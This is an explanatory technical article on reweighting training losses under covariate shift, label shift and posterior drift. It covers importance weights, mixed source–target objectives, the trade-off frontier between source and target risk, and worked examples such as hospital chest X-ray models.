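# Reweighted training under covariate and label shift: the trade-off between source and target performance

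## What does it mean to reweight a training loss toward a target distribution?

Supervised models are often used on data from a different probability distribution than the labelled examples they were trained on, although the standard theory assumes that the two distributions are the same. For example, a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients and a second hospital adopts it, or an email company trains a spam filter on its current users' mail and installs it for a new user. The source is the distribution that supplies most or all of the labelled training data, and the target is the distribution on which people will judge the model. Reweighting keeps the training examples unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts, so that the weighted average loss over source examples comes closer to the average loss on the target. Researchers study the wider problem as transfer learning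 and domain adaptation.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested each network at both hospitals. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at the NIH. The NIH network scored 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither network did clearly worse at a third site in Indiana, but that comparison was weak because the site had only 39 pneumonia cases. The two main hospitals had very different patients. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, and 34.2% of Mount Sinai images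 had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH images.

### Loss and risk

Write x for the input (the X-ray), y for the label and f for the model. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number for how wrong the prediction is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; training usually relies on a smoother stand-in such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the true label less probability. The risk of f is its expected loss under a distribution, so every model has a source risk and a target risk:

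R_S(f) = E_S[ℓ(f(x), y)]

R_T(f) = E_T[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Excess risk is the amount by which a model's risk exceeds the lowest achievable one.

A model's risk is its expected loss over a distribution, which can't be computed directly without the whole distribution. The usual alternative is empirical risk minimisation. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as choosing a loss and a class of models, replacing the expected loss with the average over the training sample, and minimising that average, typically with some regularisation. If the source and target distributions are the same, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the risk of any fixed model, and the minimiser converges to the best model in the class as the sample grows. If they differ, it converges instead to the minimiser of the source risk.

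A model's score can depend heavily on the distribution it is tested on. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on images from both hospitals together. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two hospitals, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. The mixed test set was easier because the hospital itself helped predict the label. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on that set.

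### Covariate shift, label shift and posterior drift

If source and target can differ in any way at all, source data are no guide to the target. Progress depends on assuming that something stays fixed. A joint distribution factors in two ways, as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y), and the three structural assumptions that Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, describe as common each hold one factor still. With p_S for source probabilities or densities and p_T for target ones:

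- Covariate shift: p_T(x, y) = p_T(x) p_S(y|x). The inputs have a different distribution, but the probability of each label given the input is the same. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, give the example of a disease classifier that researchers build from clinical-study participants and then apply to the general public.
- Label shift: p_T(x, y) = p_T(y) p_S(x|y). The class frequencies change, but each class looks the same. A winter outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how pneumonia appears on an X-ray.
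- Posterior drift: p_T(x, y) = p_S(x) p_T(y|x). The same inputs get different labels. In one of Cai and Wei's examples, crowd workers label most of the data and experts, who make fewer mistakes, label a small part.

Strictly defined, posterior drift means that the relation between input and label changes while the input distribution stays fixed. In practice both can change at once, and the term is useful whenever that relation has changed.

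Label shift is easy to confuse with posterior drift because both change p(y|x). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, consider a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient coughs. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the probability that a coughing patient has it rises from about 1% to about 32%. Because the disease's symptoms haven't changed, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities exactly from the old ones and the two sets of class frequencies. Posterior drift in general has no such rule. Lipton and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide they credit to Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, that label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems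 where the input causes the label.

Real cases rarely involve only one kind of shift. The different pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH suggest label shift, but label shift alone can't explain why a fixed model had different AUCs at the two hospitals. AUC depends only on how a model scores patients within each class, so if each class had looked the same at both hospitals, the AUCs would have matched. There may also be posterior drift, because different software extracted the pneumonia labels from radiologists' reports at the two sites, and any systematic disagreement between the two programs would change p(y|x).

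Evidence that inputs differ between hospitals is easier to find. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that between 18 and 29 of 48 patient variables differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. This establishes that p(x) shifted, but not that p(y|x) stayed the same. Covariate shift assumes both, and no one can check the second without target labels.

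### The importance-weighting identity

The target risk is an average over target examples, and the labelled examples mostly come from the source. A single line of algebra connects the two. For discrete x and y (with integrals in place of sums otherwise), multiply and divide by the source probability:

R_T(f) = Σ p_T(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p_S(x, y) × [p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y)] × ℓ(f(x), y) = E_S[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)]

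The ratio w(x, y) = p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) is the importance weight. An example that is three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 3. The weights average 1 over the source, so they redistribute emphasis among examples without increasing the total. The method is older than machine learning. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces it to importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another that is easier to sample.

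The identity holds for any kind of shift. What the structural assumptions buy is a simpler w, because the factor that stays fixed cancels:

- Under covariate shift, w = p_T(x) p_S(y|x) / [p_S(x) p_S(y|x)] = p_T(x) / p_S(x), which depends only on the input.
- Under label shift, w = p_T(y) p_S(x|y) / [p_S(y) p_S(x|y)] = p_T(y) / p_S(y), which depends only on the label.
- Under strict posterior drift, w = p_T(y|x) / p_S(y|x). This depends on both, and learning it takes labelled target data or some further assumption.

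Under label shift, reweighting therefore requires only one weight per class. If the two hospitals differed only by label shift, with the NIH as source and Mount Sinai as target, each NIH image with pneumonia would get a weight of about 28 (34.2% divided by 1.2%) and each image without it would get about 0.67. Under covariate shift, the weight is a function of the input, so for X-rays it must be defined for every possible image.

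In practice one minimises an average over the m labelled source examples, (1/m) Σ w_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), in place of the expectation. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed the method for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed labels. Its negative is a loss, so maximising a weighted log-likelihood is the same as minimising a weighted loss. Shimodaira showed that with plenty of data the density ratio is the best weight if the model class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true relation between input and label. Equal weights are best if the class is well-specified. At moderate sample sizes the best weights lie somewhere between equal weights and the density ratio.

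### Where the source has no data

The identity divides by p_S, so it needs p_S(x, y) > 0 wherever p_T(x, y) > 0. In other words, the source must be able to produce every kind of example the target can. This is the support condition, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) states it for covariate shift as the requirement that the source inputs' support contain that of the target inputs. If the condition fails, the weighted source average converges to only the part of the target risk that comes from the region the two distributions share. If 5% of target patients fall outside that region and the loss is at most 1, the weighted average can understate the target risk by as much as 0.05. Neither more source data nor different weights can correct this, because the source produces no examples outside the shared region to which weights could be applied.

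For label shift, the source must contain every class that occurs in the target, a mild condition that is easy to check. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) remark in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* that without prior knowledge there is no proper way to reason about a class that the source lacks.

Reweighting can be harder with high-dimensional inputs such as images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. If a network can separate two sets of images that well, their distributions barely overlap, at least at the level of pixels. Nearly every source image would then get a weight close to zero, and there would be almost no source data where the target images lie. Some of the details that identify the hospital have no medical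 meaning, such as the markers radiographers place to show left and right, so a description of the image that drops them might restore some overlap. But somebody has to find a description that does this and still keeps what matters for the diagnosis.

The condition is also asymmetric, since a source with very varied patients can cover a narrower target without the target covering the source. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that clinical models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way, as one would expect if academic hospitals saw a wider range of cases. Other differences between the hospitals could also produce this pattern.

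### The mixed objective

Full reweighting and no reweighting are the ends of a scale. The target weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the position on it:

R_α(f) = (1−α) R_S(f) + α R_T(f)

The objective is the source risk at α = 0 and the target risk at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, it can be estimated in two practical ways, depending on whether any target examples have labels.

With n labelled target examples as well as m source ones, one takes an average over each sample and combines the two:

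(1−α) × (1/m) Σ_source ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + α × (1/n) Σ_target ℓ(f(x_j), y_j)

*Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) analysed this objective as a compromise between a large but inaccurate source sample and a small but accurate target sample. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis, using the example of a spam filter whose new user has marked a few messages by hand. The learner must decide how much those few should count. Pooling all the examples sets α to n/(n+m), which is about 0.01 with 10,000 source messages and 100 from the new user. Setting α = 0.5 instead makes each of the user's messages count as much as 100 source messages. This objective needs no importance weights, and it estimates R_α correctly under any kind of shift, including posterior drift.

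If only source examples have labels, the target risk has to come from the identity. Substituting E_S[wℓ] for R_T gives

R_α(f) = E_S[(1−α+αw) ℓ(f(x), y)]

so each source example's loss gets the multiplier 1−α+αw. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use this form for label shift, with weights that they estimate from unlabelled target data, and move α toward 1 as they have more reason to trust the estimates. In the hospital example with α = 0.5, the multiplier on an NIH pneumonia image drops from about 28 to about 15, and the multiplier on an image without pneumonia rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The reweighted NIH data then behave like a population with 17.7% pneumonia, halfway between the two hospitals. This is true in general: 1−α+αw is the importance weight for a target that is itself a blend, with a share α of its examples from the real target and the rest from the source. The multiplier also never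 falls below 1−α, so short of α = 1 no source example drops out altogether. Unlike the version with target labels, this one is only as good as w and the assumptions behind it.

Lu and colleagues describe two other ways to soften the weights, both different from mixing the two risks. One raises w to a power γ between 0 and 1, called the flattening exponent. The other uses a relative weight, the target density divided by a mixture of the target and source densities, which caps the weight's size. The halfway settings of the three methods give quite different results: a weight of 28 becomes about 15 when the risks are mixed with α = 0.5, about 5.3 with γ = 0.5, and about 1.9 with an equal mixture in the denominator of the relative weight. In a toy regression by Lu and colleagues, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs on 2, flattening cut the mean squared test error from 0.145 to 0.020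 and relative weights cut it to 0.016, where noise alone accounts for 0.010.

People often choose α below 1 because large weights let a few examples dominate the fit, which raises its variance, and because the weights are often uncertain. They may also want the model to keep performing well on the source distribution, as a hospital would if it shared a model with a neighbouring hospital but still used it for its own patients.

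## When do the source and the target favour different classifiers?

With unlimited data, training finds the exact minimiser of its objective, so α matters only if the classifier with the lowest source risk (α = 0) differs from the one with the lowest target risk (α = 1). If one classifier minimises both risks, it also minimises every mixture of them, and with finite data α then affects only how precisely training estimates that classifier. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) write in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that procedures fitted directly to source data may be suboptimal for the target. Whether they are depends on the kind of shift and the class of models.

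### Covariate shift with a rich enough model

Start with a classifier that can take any form at all. Its risk is a sum over inputs,

R(f) = Σ_x p(x) × E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x]

and the prediction at one input puts no constraint on the prediction at another. One can therefore minimise each term separately, and the factor p(x) has no influence on which prediction minimises its term. Under covariate shift the rest of the term is the same in source and target. With the zero-one loss and two classes, the answer for both is to predict the positive class wherever p(y=1|x) exceeds 1/2. This is the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error under a distribution, and here the two distributions share it. The exception, again, is an input that never occurs in the source.

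Most models can't take any form, because a limited set of parameters θ determines all their predictions at once. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a course on transfer learning, explain in a few lines why such a model still needs no weights if its class is well-specified, as Shimodaira found. Write p*(y|x) for the true label probabilities and p_θ(y|x) for the model's, and take the negative log-likelihood as the loss. At any single input the expected loss splits in two:

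E[−log p_θ(y|x)] = E[−log p*(y|x)] + KL(p*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

The first part doesn't involve θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y p*(y|x) log[p*(y|x) / p_θ(y|x)], which is zero if the model's probabilities at x are exactly right and positive otherwise. Averaging their sum over p_S(x) gives the source risk, and averaging it over p_T(x) gives the target risk. A well-specified class contains some θ* that makes the divergence zero at every input, so θ* minimises both risks.

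Second, the source data must be sufficient to distinguish θ* from other parameter values. Feng and Tian describe this requirement as good curvature of the source risk around θ*. If every source patient were 50 years old, infinitely many lines relating age to the log-odds of disease would fit the data equally well, and most of those lines would be wrong for a target population of other ages.

When both requirements are met, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same θ* and differ only in variance. Shimodaira had compared the unweighted fit only with other weightings. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) considered every possible method and proved that, for a broad family of parametric models, none improves on the unweighted fit's worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

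The argument holds under a weaker condition than correct specification. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, define such a condition, pointwise domination, under which one model in the class has the lowest expected loss at every input. That model is then best for any distribution of inputs. For example, a cut-off on a blood test doesn't give exact probabilities, but if disease is more likely than not above a certain level and less likely than not below it, the cut-off at that level makes the fewest errors for any mix of patients. Whether one model dominates also depends on the loss. A cut-off set by logistic regression may change with the mix of patients if the true probability curve isn't logistic.

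### Misspecified models

If no parameter makes the divergence zero everywhere, avoiding errors at some inputs means making errors at others. The risk is an average weighted by p(x), so the best compromise depends on which inputs are common.

The simplest example is a regression. Suppose y = x² with no noise, and the model is a straight line. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the line with the lowest squared error is y = x − 1/6. If they are uniform between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the first line predicts about 1.8 and the second about 3.8. More data from the first interval would only make the estimate of the first line more precise.

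Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, study this dependence for linear regression in general. The usual theory treats the inputs as fixed and ignores their distribution, which is legitimate if the true relation is linear. If it is nonlinear, the slope depends on the input distribution. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) summarises this as "it matters where the regressors fall", where the regressors are the inputs. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a fitted quantity as well-specified, for a given relation between input and label, if it is the same for all acceptable input distributions. By this definition, a fit is well-specified if covariate shift creates no conflict between source and target.

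The definition suggests a check that needs no target data. Wen and colleagues credit the idea to the econometrician Halbert White, who in 1981 proposed reweighting one's own sample and refitting. Without misspecification, the weighted and unweighted estimates approach the same limit, so a large gap between them suggests misspecification. Wen and colleagues instead consider a set of plausible shifts and compare the worst-case loss of the ordinary unweighted fit over that set with the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the class can reach. If the two losses differ, then under mild conditions on the set, no single model is best for all the shifts, and reweighting could help for some of them. Equal losses don't prove that one model is best for all the shifts, but Wen and colleagues consider the counterexamples contrived and found none in their experiments.

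Wen and colleagues illustrate how much misspecification matters in practice with three cases for a straight-line model on the interval from −1.5 to 2.5. In the first, the truth is a cubic curve. No line fits it over the whole interval, but some line fits it fairly well between −0.5 and 0.5, so reweighting could help a great deal if the target inputs all fall in that range. In the second, the best line stays within a small distance ε of the true curve throughout, so its excess squared error is at most ε² under any input distribution. In the third, the truth is a line except at a single point, which might represent a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. Reweighting would matter there only if the target consisted largely of such patients.

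Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to make most problems approximately well-specified. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, had already answered the criticism that a complex enough model removes the need for weights, pointing out that very complex models have very high variance. People therefore choose a model of intermediate complexity, usually by cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out data. Held-out source data give a biased score for the target, so weights are needed at that stage. Flexible models can also be misspecified, for instance if the class contains only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, proved for one flexible method,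 kernel ridge regression, that the limit of the fit then depends on the weights. The disagreement is mostly about degree. A richer class reduces the possible conflict between source and target, and whether the remaining conflict is worth correcting depends on how far the inputs have shifted.

### A three-point example

Three points A, B and C lie in that order on a line, and their labels are +, − and +. The classifier must predict + above a threshold and − below it. The source has probability 0.2 on A, 0.5 on B and 0.3 on C. The target has 0.5 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.3 on C. Each point has the same label in both, so this is pure covariate shift, and the importance weights are 2.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 1 for C.

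Only four classifiers are possible:

| Points predicted + | Source error | Target error | Error under the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3α |
| B, C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.3α |
| none | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3α |

A threshold that classifies A correctly must lie below A, so it misclassifies B. The source has more probability on B than on A, so its best classifier predicts + only for C and misclassifies A. The target has more probability on A than on B, so its best classifier predicts + for all three points and misclassifies B. Each classifier has an error of 0.2 on its own distribution and 0.5 on the other.

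Under the mixed objective, these two classifiers tie at α = 0.5, each with an error of 0.35. The best classifier changes only at that value, from the one with the lowest source error to the one with the lowest target error as α increases. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 therefore gives the same classifier as no reweighting.

The source and target favour different classifiers here only because the model is restricted to a single threshold. A classifier with two thresholds would make no errors on either distribution by predicting + for A, − for B and + for C. A misspecified model can also have the same best classifier for both distributions. If the target probabilities were 0.1 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.65 for C, the inputs would have shifted and the model would still be misspecified, but B would still be more likely than A, so predicting + only for C would be best for both.

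### Label shift

Under label shift the conflict usually reaches the Bayes classifier itself, so a more flexible model doesn't remove it. The class frequencies enter Bayes' rule, so p(y|x) changes with them, as it did for the coughing patients. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general formula. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) in both distributions. Label shift means that the left-hand sides are equal, and solving for the target probability gives

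p_T(y|x) = [p_T(y) / p_S(y)] p_S(y|x) / Σ_k [p_T(k) / p_S(k)] p_S(k|x)

where k runs over the classes. Each source probability gets multiplied by its class's importance weight, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

With two classes, it is easier to work with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The target odds for an input are the source odds times a constant, which is the overall class odds in the target divided by those in the source. For the two hospitals in the X-ray study, the constant would be about 43 if label shift were the only difference. A patient with a 10% probability of pneumonia at the NIH would then have about an 83% probability at Mount Sinai. To minimise errors, a classifier would have to label that patient healthy at the NIH and ill at Mount Sinai. The cut-off, measured in NIH probabilities, would fall from 50%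 at the NIH to about 2.3% at Mount Sinai.

Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, use the same reasoning for datasets in which one class is rare. They argue that people who complain about such data implicitly care about a different target, a hypothetical population with equal class frequencies. In their example each class follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the means are a distance d apart. The best classifier for the source misses a fraction

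Φ(−d/2 + (1/d) log(π₀/π₁))

of the rare class, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and π₀ and π₁ are the source frequencies of the common and rare classes. For the balanced target the logarithm vanishes. Take d = 2 and a rare class that makes up 1% of the source. The best source classifier misses about 90% of the rare class, and the best balanced one misses about 16%. This isn't a failure of training, since the source classifier has the lowest error anyone can achieve on the source, about 0.95%. But that is hardly better than never predicting the rare class, which gives 1%, and on the balanced target the same classifier has an error of about 45%.

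Saerens and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with 20 input variables. In each of ten runs, they trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class, then tested it on sets with other class frequencies. Correcting the outputs with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of the test set, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. The correction made no difference when it made up 60%.

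This correction needs no retraining. If a model estimates the source probabilities accurately, one set of parameters can serve both populations with a different cut-off for each. For logistic regression, multiplying the odds by a constant only changes the intercept. Conflict under label shift is therefore often milder than it appears from the error rates, because the same ranking of inputs works for both populations and only the cut-off differs. A misspecified model may not give accurate source probabilities, and then correcting its outputs isn't equivalent to retraining with weights.

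The Bayes classifier changes only if some inputs have probabilities between the old cut-off and the new one. If the classes are perfectly separable, every probability is 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds has no effect. Xia and Klusowski's formula approaches this case as d grows and the term with the logarithm shrinks. But the model must also be able to separate the classes. In the three-point example, suppose that only the class frequencies change, from 50% to 80% positive. Points A, B and C then have probabilities 0.32, 0.2 and 0.48. The best threshold moves from between B and C to below A, even though the label at every point is still certain.

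### Posterior drift

Posterior drift can make the two risks conflict even for a model that represents each distribution perfectly. Suppose an input is positive 30% of the time in the source and 80% of the time in the target. Predicting negative has the lower error rate in the source (30% versus 70%), while predicting positive has the lower error rate in the target (20% versus 80%). No single prediction is best for both, and a larger model or more data will not change that. The conflict can be removed only by giving the model an input that identifies which distribution each example comes from, so that its prediction can differ between the two.

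The source and target can have different label probabilities and still favour the same classifier. Cai and Wei assume that the source and target probabilities always lie on the same side of 1/2, so both distributions have the same Bayes classifier. In their crowdsourcing example, this means that workers are right at least half the time on every question. If workers are right 70% of the time and experts 95%, the more common label is the same, but the workers' answers are a noisier guide to it. The condition would fail for a question that most workers get wrong. It also applies only to the predicted label, since a model trained to output probabilities should output 70% for workers and 95% for experts.

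*A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) assumes that the source and target have different Bayes classifiers. Wang and Ning let the class boundary move by a simple transformation, such as a translation or rotation, and estimate that movement from a small labelled target sample.

Even under Cai and Wei's condition, the source and target can favour different classifiers when the model is restricted, because drift changes how much error a wrong prediction adds at each input. Give the three points equal probability, and let A, B and C be positive 60%, 10% and 90% of the time in the source and 90%, 40% and 90% in the target. The Bayes classifier is +, −, + in both. Departing from it at A adds little error in the source and a lot in the target, and the reverse is true at B. The best single threshold again departs from it at A for the source and at B for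 the target.

The table below is for classification error with unlimited data. It assumes that the source covers every input found in the target. A model class is "sufficient" if it contains the Bayes classifiers of both distributions.

| Type of shift | Sufficient model class | Misspecified model class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | No conflict | Possible, depending on where the inputs fall |
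| Label shift | Usually a conflict; none if the classes are perfectly separable | Possible, even with separable classes |
| Posterior drift | Conflict wherever the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 1/2 | Possible, even if they lie on the same side everywhere |

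## How does the best classifier move as weight passes from source to target?

If the source and target favour different classifiers, the minimiser of R_α must change between α = 0 and α = 1. It may jump, as in the three-point example, or shift gradually. With unlimited data, one can work out the path exactly.

### The two risks move in opposite directions

Whatever path the minimiser takes, raising α never raises its target risk and never lowers its source risk. To see why, let f minimise the mixed risk at α = a and let g minimise it at a larger value, α = b. Write ΔS = R_S(g) − R_S(f) and ΔT = R_T(g) − R_T(f) for the changes in the two risks. At a, f does at least as well as g, and at b, g does at least as well as f:

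(1−a) ΔS + a ΔT ≥ 0

(1−b) ΔS + b ΔT ≤ 0

Subtracting the inequality for b from the one for a gives (b−a)(ΔS − ΔT) ≥ 0, so ΔS ≥ ΔT. If ΔT were positive, ΔS would be too, and the inequality for b would fail. So ΔT ≤ 0, and the inequality for a then gives ΔS ≥ 0.

This argument makes no assumptions about the loss, the model class or the kind of shift. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) obtain the same result in *SURF* for smooth objectives, where the two risks also change continuously with the weight.

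The result applies only to the risks in the objective. If training minimises cross-entropy, raising α can't raise the target cross-entropy, but it can still raise the target error rate. With finite data, the guarantee covers the average losses on the training samples, not the true risks.

The minimisers also have to be exact. If each fit only comes within ε of the lowest mixed risk, then by the same algebra the target risk can rise by as much as ε(2−a−b)/(b−a) between α = a and α = b. With ε = 0.001, the possible rise is only 0.001 between α = 0 and α = 1, but about 0.1 between α = 0.50 and α = 0.51. The target risk may therefore go up between neighbouring values of α only because training is imperfect.

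Several classifiers can tie for the lowest mixed risk, but α still nearly always determines the source and target risks. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that for all but countably many values of α strictly between 0 and 1, all exact minimisers have the same source risk and the same target risk. The result does not require convexity or continuity.

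On a graph of mixed risk against α, each classifier is a straight line from its source risk at α = 0 to its target risk at α = 1. The lowest mixed risk follows the lower edge of all the lines. Where two classifiers with different pairs of risks tie for the lowest mixed risk, their lines cross and the edge has a corner. The edge is concave, so it has at most countably many corners. The three-point example has one, at α = 0.5.

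Ties can be a much bigger problem at α = 0, which the theorem excludes. Classifiers that agree on every source input but disagree elsewhere all have the same source risk, however much their target risks differ. Among these classifiers, any positive α favours those with lower target risk.

### Which compromises mixing can reach

Each classifier is a point in the plane, with its source risk on the horizontal axis and its target risk on the vertical axis. A classifier lies on the source–target frontier (a Pareto front) if no other classifier is at least as good on both risks and better on one. Points with equal mixed risk lie on a straight line with slope −(1−α)/α. Minimising the mixed risk means sliding this line down and to the left as far as possible while it still touches the set of classifiers.

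Minimizing the mixed risk can't select a classifier that lies in a dent in the frontier, above the line joining two other classifiers. In the three-point example, the two best classifiers have source and target errors of (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2). If the model class also contained a classifier with an error of 0.38 on both, it would be on the frontier, and anyone who cared most about the worse of the two errors would choose it. But no value of α selects it, because its mixed risk is always 0.38, while the lower of the other two mixed risks is never above 0.35.

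In general, varying the weights reaches every point on a wholly convex frontier but only the two extremes of a wholly concave one, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). In the numerical tests in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), the solution likewise switched between the endpoints of a concave frontier.

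For many common models, the frontier has no dents. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so averaging the parameters of two fitted models gives a model whose risk on each distribution is no higher than the average of their risks. Randomising also removes dents. Choosing between the two three-point classifiers with a coin flip gives an expected error of 0.35 on both distributions, which is lower than 0.38. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Jiang and colleagues prove that weighting still reaches the whole frontier if some one-to-one change of variables makes both objectives strongly convex, but that is a strong assumption for a network trained on images.

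### A label-shift example

Suppose a single test score x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each class, with mean −1 in class 0 and +1 in class 1. Class 1 makes up 10% of the source and 50% of the target. Mixing the risks is the same as training on a population in which class 1 has frequency

π = (1−α) × 0.1 + α × 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4α

The density of class 1 at x, divided by that of class 0, is exp(−(x−1)²/2) / exp(−(x+1)²/2) = exp(2x). By Bayes' rule the odds of class 1 are therefore exp(2x) × π/(1−π). The best classifier predicts class 1 where these odds exceed 1, which means where x is above the cut-off

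t = ½ log((1−π)/π)

With this cut-off, the classifier misses a fraction Φ(t−1) of class 1 and wrongly flags a fraction Φ(−t−1) of class 0, where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At α = 0 the miss rate is the one that Xia and Klusowski's formula gives for means a distance 2 apart. Weighting the two error rates by the class frequencies in each population gives the source and target errors:

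| α | Frequency of class 1 | Cut-off | Source error | Target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.070 | 0.279 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.098 | 0.180 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.124 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |

Moving from α = 0 to α = 1 lowers the target error by 0.120 and raises the source error by 0.089. Setting α = 0.5 achieves about 82% of that reduction in target error with about 31% of the increase in source error. The classifier misses 54% of class 1 at α = 0, 28% at α = 0.5, and 16% at α = 1.

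The early steps are cheap because the source risk is flat at its own minimum. A small move away from the source's best cut-off hardly changes the source error, but it lowers the target error at once. More precisely, a small move away from the minimiser at α leaves the mixed risk unchanged to first order, so along a smooth frontier

(1−α) dR_S + α dR_T = 0

α therefore determines how much target risk falls as source risk rises. At α = 0.25, target risk falls by three units for each further unit of source risk. At α = 0.5 it falls by one unit, and at α = 0.75 by only a third of a unit.

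The figures of 82% and 31% are specific to this example. If class 1 made up only 1% of the source, half-way mixing would give about 89% of the total reduction in target risk and about 37% of the total increase in source risk. In general, though, moving from α = 0 to α = 0.5 can never add more to the source risk than it takes off the target risk, because the minimiser at α = 0.5 has the lowest possible sum of the two risks.

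Choosing an intermediate α also amounts to choosing how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms. Training at α = 0.5 gives the same cut-off as training on the source and counting each missed case of class 1 as about 3.9 false alarms. At α = 1, each miss counts as 9 false alarms. Xia and Klusowski note that their analysis extends from balanced classes to any class frequencies, which covers applications where one mistake is worse than the other. A hospital might then want π = 0.3 because it reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

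Equal steps in α don't give equal steps along the frontier. Jiang and colleagues measure the movement by arc length, the distance the pair of risks travels on the plot. In the Gaussian example, moving α from 0 to 0.25 covers about 39% of the total distance, and the halfway point comes at α ≈ 0.36. Their method estimates this distance from a few fits, then chooses further weights so that the resulting models are evenly spaced along the frontier. A small uniform grid in α would put too few models near the source in this example.

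### Three ways to interpolate

Mixing the risks, flattening the weights with an exponent γ, and using relative weights all go from no weighting to full weighting, but in between they in effect train on different populations. We can compare these populations by their densities, each of which is the source density multiplied by the weight that the method gives an example.

- Mixing the risks: (1−α+αw) p_S = (1−α) p_S + α p_T. This is the weighted arithmetic mean of the two densities.
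- Flattening: w^γ p_S = p_S^(1−γ) p_T^γ, which is their weighted geometric mean.
- Relative weights: with η as the target's share of the mixture in the denominator, p_S p_T / [η p_T + (1−η) p_S] = 1 / [η/p_S + (1−η)/p_T]. This is their weighted harmonic mean, in which the target has a share of 1−η.

Lu and colleagues define the last parameter, η, in the opposite direction from α and γ, so η = 0 means full importance weighting and η = 1 means none.

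Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove the geometric and harmonic results for covariate shift and place all three methods in a single family,

[(1−λ) p_S^r + λ p_T^r]^(1/r)

where λ is the share of the target. The power r is 1 for the arithmetic mean and −1 for the harmonic mean, and it approaches 0 for the geometric mean. Every r gives a curve from the source density to the target density, and changing r changes the route.

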